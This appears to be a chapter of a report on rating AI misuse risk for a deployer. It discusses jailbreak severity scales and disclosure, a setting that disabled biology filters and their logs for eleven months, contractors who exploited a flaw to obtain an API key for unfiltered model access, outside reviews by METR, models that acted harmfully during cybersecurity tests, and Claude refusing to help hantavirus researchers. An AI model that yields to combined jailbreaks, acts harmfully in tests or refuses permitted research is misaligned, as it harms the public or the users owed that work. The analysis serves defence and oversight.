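Jailbreaks are more severe when they can be combined into one attack. Suppose an attack has five steps and five narrow jailbreaks each unlock one of them. The fifth to be found completes the attack, but it looks no more serious than the others to the person who reports it. Anthropic's draft lets the scorer raise the level in such a case, but only someone who can see every open finding will notice the combination. An attacker could also use different companies' models for different steps, and then no single developer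 would have the full list.

*The AI Security Landscape*, congressional testimony by the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, describes a mechanism through which the Forum's six member companies share information about threats. The Forum's *Publications* page dates the announcement of the agreement to March 2025. The arrangement doesn't cover developers outside the Forum, such as xAI, or the thousands of deployers.

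### Why the first scales cover cyber misuse

The Fable 5 dispute was about hacking, which largely explains the scope of Anthropic's draft. Capability gain is also easier to measure in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic could give the same code to several weaker models and see what they found. An equally direct comparison for a biological weapon would require something like the eight-week laboratory trial described earlier, and even that trial's results were uncertain.

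A biological version would need different weights, because a useful answer about a pathogen stays useful, while an attack on a software flaw loses much of its value once defenders patch the flaw. A jailbreak that released a single such answer about a pathogen might deserve the highest level despite having almost no breadth. 0DIN's score covers chemical and biological subjects, but it measures how complete an answer is, not how much it would help an attacker. According to its *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community*, 0DIN uses the score to sort hundreds of submissions a month, and a quick measure of completeness may be good enough for that task.

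The cyber scales don't cover ordinary fraud either. If someone finds a way to make the shop's assistant write convincing scam messages, the shop shouldn't expect the developer to publish a CJS level for that jailbreak.

### How findings reach developers

In software security, a researcher usually reports a flaw to the vendor privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. Jailbreaks don't yet have an equally settled process. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and has promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026)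 contrasts Anthropic's programme with ChatGPT's bug bounty, which still excluded jailbreaks at the time.

How people handle a jailbreak report can change the jailbreak's score. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0 for discoverability, but the same technique gets the maximum score once it is public. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers well. It also makes the score fragile, because someone else may independently find the technique and publish it the same day. An assessor should consider how hard the jailbreak was to find as well as how many people know about it.

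Fixing a jailbreak in one model may leave others exposed. 0DIN's emphasis on the number of affected vendors is useful because it identifies who else needs a warning. Anthropic has agreed to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. This might prevent another dispute in which officials hear about a finding from someone else.

The shop is likely to be among the last to learn of a jailbreak. Its contract could require the developer to report any jailbreak above an agreed severity, along with the affected models and the date of the fix. The shop doesn't need the technique itself, and the fewer people who have it the better.

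### From a score to the shop's rating

A published score describes a jailbreak of a model, so the shop still has to work out what the score means for the assistant. Resilient Cyber says the same jailbreak creates entirely different risks in a customer service chatbot and in a model that can operate a company's systems without supervision. Kumari reports that Microsoft takes a similar view and would judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone.

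A jailbreak can score low and still be a serious problem for the shop. Suppose the assistant can now issue refunds, and a customer finds a way to make it pay refunds that nobody is owed. The jailbreak gives the customer no hacking ability beyond what existing tools offer, so the capability gain could be zero and the score CJS-0, even though the shop could lose thousands within hours.

The four axes are nevertheless a useful list of questions. Capability gain and breadth affect the severity of a harm, while ease of weaponization and discoverability affect its likelihood. In the invented example from earlier, the assessor gave a jailbreak a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 1, so the product was 4 and the rating was low. If a researcher reports a new jailbreak privately and the developer blocks it the same day, the assessor has little reason to change either number. If the jailbreak is public,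 works on the shop's own assistant and succeeds on the first try, she might raise the likelihood to 4. The product would then be 16, a high rating, until the shop had tested the fix itself.

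## Ratings that proved too optimistic

An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak if no filter is checking the conversation. The shop's fifth premise is that the safeguards cover all of the assistant's traffic and stay in place, which rules this out. Anthropic made the same assumption in a rating that it published in February 2026 and had to correct six months later.

### Eleven months without biology filters

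Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 considered the risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources might use a model to obtain non-novel chemical or biological weapons. It rated this risk "very low but not negligible". To support the rating, Anthropic listed the safeguards on its more capable models, including filters it had tested by paying people to attack them, a search for widely available universal jailbreaks, and manual vetting of anyone it exempted from the filters.

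By then, the filters had already been off for about nine months on Anthropic's traffic from contractors who talk to its models and judge their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026, none of which the biology filters blocked.

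The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking anything and the system from recording what they flagged. An employee looking for alerts from the contractors' platforms would have found none, as if nobody had tried to misuse the models.

The contractors were in effect exempt from the filters, and vetting didn't make up for this. Only the outside vendors who supplied the contractors had vetted them. Anthropic admits that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the attackers covered by its non-novel weapons threshold. It also thinks that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job with one of them, for example as a red-teamer.

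Anthropic discovered the problem after publishing the February report, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). In August, Anthropic wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The assessment's scope was therefore too narrow. Paying people to attack a filter tests how strong it is when it's running, but could not have revealed that it was off for other people.

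A small gap in coverage can matter more than the quality of the filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 10,000 harmful attempts and a filter stops 99% of those it checks. If it checks everything, 100 attempts get through. If 1% of the attempts arrive by a route the filter doesn't cover, 199 get through. Improving the filter so that it stops 99.9% would only reduce the total to about 110, because the 100 attempts on the uncovered route would still get through. The total would grow if attackers learned about that route and moved to it.

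A shop can easily check whether its filter covers every request. It can compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the filter checked, and any difference is traffic that went around the filter. It can also send a test message through every route to the model, including the phone line, the mobile app and any version its staff use, choosing a message that the filter should block. It should then confirm that the filter blocked the message each time and that each block appears in the log. If Anthropic had run such a test daily on its contractors' platforms, it would probably have found the faulty setting within a day or two.

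### Looking for misuse afterwards

The system had recorded no alerts, so Anthropic had to go back to the conversations. It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for harmful biological content in what the contractors had written, and staff then read some of the transcripts the model flagged.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems | 757 | 0 |
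| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That is fairly good evidence about the 62 ordinary transcripts and much weaker evidence about the red-teaming ones. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 in the table, about 35 of the 378 could have been misuse and the sample would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of missing them all. Red-teaming is also the job that Anthropic thinks a hostile person could have got. Red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things, so someone who wanted the answers for their own use would have looked like a diligent employee. A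 better review would have covered more of these transcripts and included a check for contractors who kept asking about one subject long after the assignment required it.

The point about short conversations is reasonable but has limits. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity blog, explains the reasoning, which is that serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. But the contractors had eleven months and averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so a patient person could have split a long project into short conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, another commentary, objects that a single conversation might be enough for someone stuck on one particular problem.

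Still, there is no sign that anyone did either of these things. The review was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. Under zero data retention, a failure that disabled both the filter and its log would have left nothing to review.

### Why the rating rose anyway

Anthropic now rates the February risk as "low" instead of "very low", and gives the same rating for August. A review found no misuse, but a risk rating is a judgement of what could have happened, and 50,000 people whom Anthropic hadn't vetted could have used its models without filters.

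That explains the correction to February's rating. The filters were running again by August, so the higher rating for that month has more to do with the rest of the system, where Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A company that overlooked 133 million exchanges for most of a year should be less confident that it knows about all its other traffic.

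A second incident on the same platforms supports that view. In April 2026, someone outside the company told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biology filters. Anthropic reported that nobody had taken the model itself or reached customers' data. It contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had been able to use the key for several weeks before the tip.

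The correction is hard to interpret more precisely because, as Mowshowitz points out, "very low" and "low" don't seem to have strict definitions. Hall and Atherton's scale at least attaches a frequency to each level of likelihood. Anthropic's labels have changed as follows:

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
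| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| A misaligned model acting harmfully in a high-stakes setting | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |

All four risks now have the same label, although they differ enormously in kind and probably in size. Anthropic's estimates for novel weapons illustrate how wide a range one label can cover. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given group tries to develop such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident. The product of the highest figures is 400 times the product of the lowest. He thinks even the highest figures are too optimistic, particularly about accidents.

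Definitions can also change between reports. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, the threshold for novel weapons covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, whereas the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers. The Next Web notes that, by Anthropic's account, its models may already significantly help relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, since almost any capable model gives an expert some help. But a reader who compared only the verdicts in the two reports could conclude that nothing had changed.

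None of the four rated risks covers cyberattacks, even though the espionage campaign and the thefts described earlier all involved hacking. A deployer that took "low" as a summary of how people could misuse Claude would be relying on ratings that leave out the kind of misuse Anthropic has documented most thoroughly. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls the labels the least interesting part of the document and the incident write-ups the most useful, because the write-ups make specific claims that could turn out to be false. That seems right for a deployer like the shop, which can't do much with the word "low" but can read about a setting that disabled both a filter and its log, then check whether it has a similar setting.

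### The reported change to GPT-5's rating

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had rated GPT-5 as high for biological risk, then lowered the rating in autumn 2025 while staff were still finding bad answers. This is a press account of an internal decision, so it is weaker evidence than the correction that Anthropic published itself.

Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't establish that the lower rating was wrong. Lowering a precautionary High rating would be reasonable if later tests ruled out the ability. Bad answers from the finished product are mainly evidence that refusals or filters are failing, and OpenAI's capability rating doesn't take those safeguards into account. Such answers are relevant to the rating only if they give dangerous help beyond the rating's 2021 baseline.

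However, the timing would matter a great deal if the lower rating also led to weaker safeguards, because relaxing protection against biological misuse is especially risky while staff are still finding failures in it. OpenAI later rated the GPT-5.6 models High in biology, so any lower rating did not apply to that generation. A deployer that learns of a downgrade should ask which tests justified it and whether the filters on the version it buys have changed.

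### Why deployers' ratings are harder to check

The coverage premise can also fail in a deployer's feature. The safeguards on Gap's assistant were misconfigured, a problem similar to Anthropic's filter gap, though much smaller. But an outsider can't tell whether Gap's rating was wrong without knowing what it was. Gap might have expected occasional embarrassment and accepted it.

Most deployers have no reason to publish a misuse rating, so a reporter who gets a support assistant to misbehave can print what it wrote but can't compare it with the company's own assessment. Public safety claims are easier to test. If a manufacturer advertises a talking toy as safe for children, any parent can check by asking the toy an awkward question. A shop that promises only quick answers about parcels has made no public claim about misuse.

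The harm can also be hard to trace. Someone who loses money to a fake delivery notice will probably complain to their bank, and neither of them will know which chatbot, if any, wrote the message. The evidence may be divided between the shop, its supplier and the model's developer. If a reporter publishes an embarrassing failure, the shop can change the assistant the same afternoon, and then nobody else can reproduce the failure.

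A single incident wouldn't disprove a low rating, because low doesn't mean zero. The shop can make the rating testable by writing it as a prediction, such as an average of one confirmed case a year of someone using the assistant for fraud. If it then found four cases in the first year, the prediction would almost certainly be too low, since an average of one would produce four or more cases only about one year in fifty. Finding no cases would be weaker evidence, because the shop would first have to know how many its monitoring misses.

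### Ratings that may have been too high

Some ratings are probably too pessimistic, but that is harder to demonstrate. If a company rates a model as dangerous, adds strict filters and sees no attack, it can't tell from that whether the filters prevented an attack or there was never one to prevent.

The laboratory trial with 153 novices partly tests Anthropic's decision to apply its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, because the trial took place that summer. Its main result suggests that the models of the time helped beginners less with laboratory work than a cautious assessor had to allow for, but the trial was too small to settle the matter. Anthropic also had to decide before the results existed.

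The August report has a more explicit example, though it concerns misalignment rather than misuse. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in which models acted harmfully during cybersecurity tests. It added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". According to The Next Web, some senior people at the company argued for each level. Mowshowitz thinks "low" is the least that the evidence supports and would lean towards "medium".

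A rating that is too high can also do harm. Claude refused to help researchers during the hantavirus outbreak, and the suspension of Fable 5 took a useful model away from everyone for over two weeks. These harms are easier to see than a disaster that didn't happen, so a company will get more complaints about too much caution than about too little. It should record in advance what evidence would justify lowering a precautionary rating, because otherwise the rating may depend on how many customers complain.

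### Which failures become public

We can't tell from the known cases how often ratings are wrong. Low-rated features that cause no trouble go unreported, and many wrong ratings are never discovered because nobody misuses the feature or nobody notices the misuse. Anthropic later corrected one of the four ratings in its February report for the period that rating originally covered. Four ratings from one company are far too few to generalise from, although an error rate of one in four would be alarming.

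The published cases also depend heavily on who is willing to publish. The Next Web observes that none of Anthropic's rivals has released anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. In September 2026, Anthropic also said that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of people potentially misusing its platform to develop biological weapons, according to *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026).

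Anthropic then published five case studies of its own. The people involved were working scientists, and the company acknowledged that it couldn't be certain whether they meant harm, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The number of successful detections of biological misuse could therefore be anywhere from zero to five.

Suppose one developer has two gaps in its safeguards and publishes both, while another has ten and publishes none. A shop that chose its supplier by counting bad headlines would choose the second. It would do better to ask each developer what problems it has found in its own safeguards over the past year. If a developer with millions of users says it found none, that should count against it, because it's more likely that nobody looked than that there was nothing to find.

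The August report moderately reassured Mowshowitz, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones Anthropic described and hadn't expected the company to disclose them. His reassurance depended on Anthropic not having left out the worst mistakes, which is hard to check because the company redacted at least one incident in full.

### What an outside reviewer adds

A reviewer from outside the company has less reason to hope for a low rating, but the review's usefulness depends on what the reviewer can see.

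In the section of its February report about automated research, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR examined that section, using the report and some non-public material, and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been very low, but nobody should rely on that claim until someone supplies a better argument for it.

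Anthropic's August report rated the same risk as "low", with less confidence than before. Possible reasons for the change include METR's criticism and the fact that Anthropic's clearest tests of research ability had stopped registering gains.

METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May. The original covers the report as METR first received it, and the updated one accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR recommends the original. Publishing both is good practice, because otherwise a company could fix weak passages before anyone saw the criticism and make its first draft look better than it was. The updated review still finds the argument inadequate.

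A review of this kind is good at finding steps that don't follow, but it would have been much less likely to find the filter gap. The argument for February's weapons rating could have been logically valid, because the fault was in a premise its authors believed and in platforms they hadn't thought to mention. To find the gap, an outsider would have had to ask for a list of every route to the models, and that list might have been incomplete.

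Finding that kind of error usually requires access to the systems. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic considered none of them as severe as the ones it already knew about. Mowshowitz came to see that this is less comforting than it sounds, because it means the company already knew of worse ones.

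METR had much less evidence to work with when it reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's own models, had the widest access to the evidence of any reviewer. Anthropic gave an instance of it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the same section for omissions and misleading statements. Its 24-minute review described the section as largely faithful but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and criticised the redaction of the incident mentioned above.

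To its credit, Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. But a model trained by the company is a strange choice to review a report on whether that company's models are trustworthy. The model's review is useful as a list of things for a person to look into, though it can't replace a review by an outsider with the same access.

Anthropic could veto publication of the October review and redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after the company's feedback, but they state that their conclusions didn't change and that Anthropic redacted nothing, so readers can give this review some weight. But where a company holds a veto, the absence of a critical review means little, because the company may have blocked one. METR expects different terms for future work.

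Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to the company's record of policy changes. The trust hadn't requested a review of the August report. The filter gap would have been a good reason to request one, since a reviewer could have checked whether other platforms had the same setting.

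The shop can't commission METR, but it can copy the useful parts of the arrangement. Someone who didn't work on the assistant could spend a day looking for routes to the model that the rating leaves out, with access to the settings and logs as well as the written assessment. That person should report directly to whoever accepts the risk, without needing the assistant team's approval.
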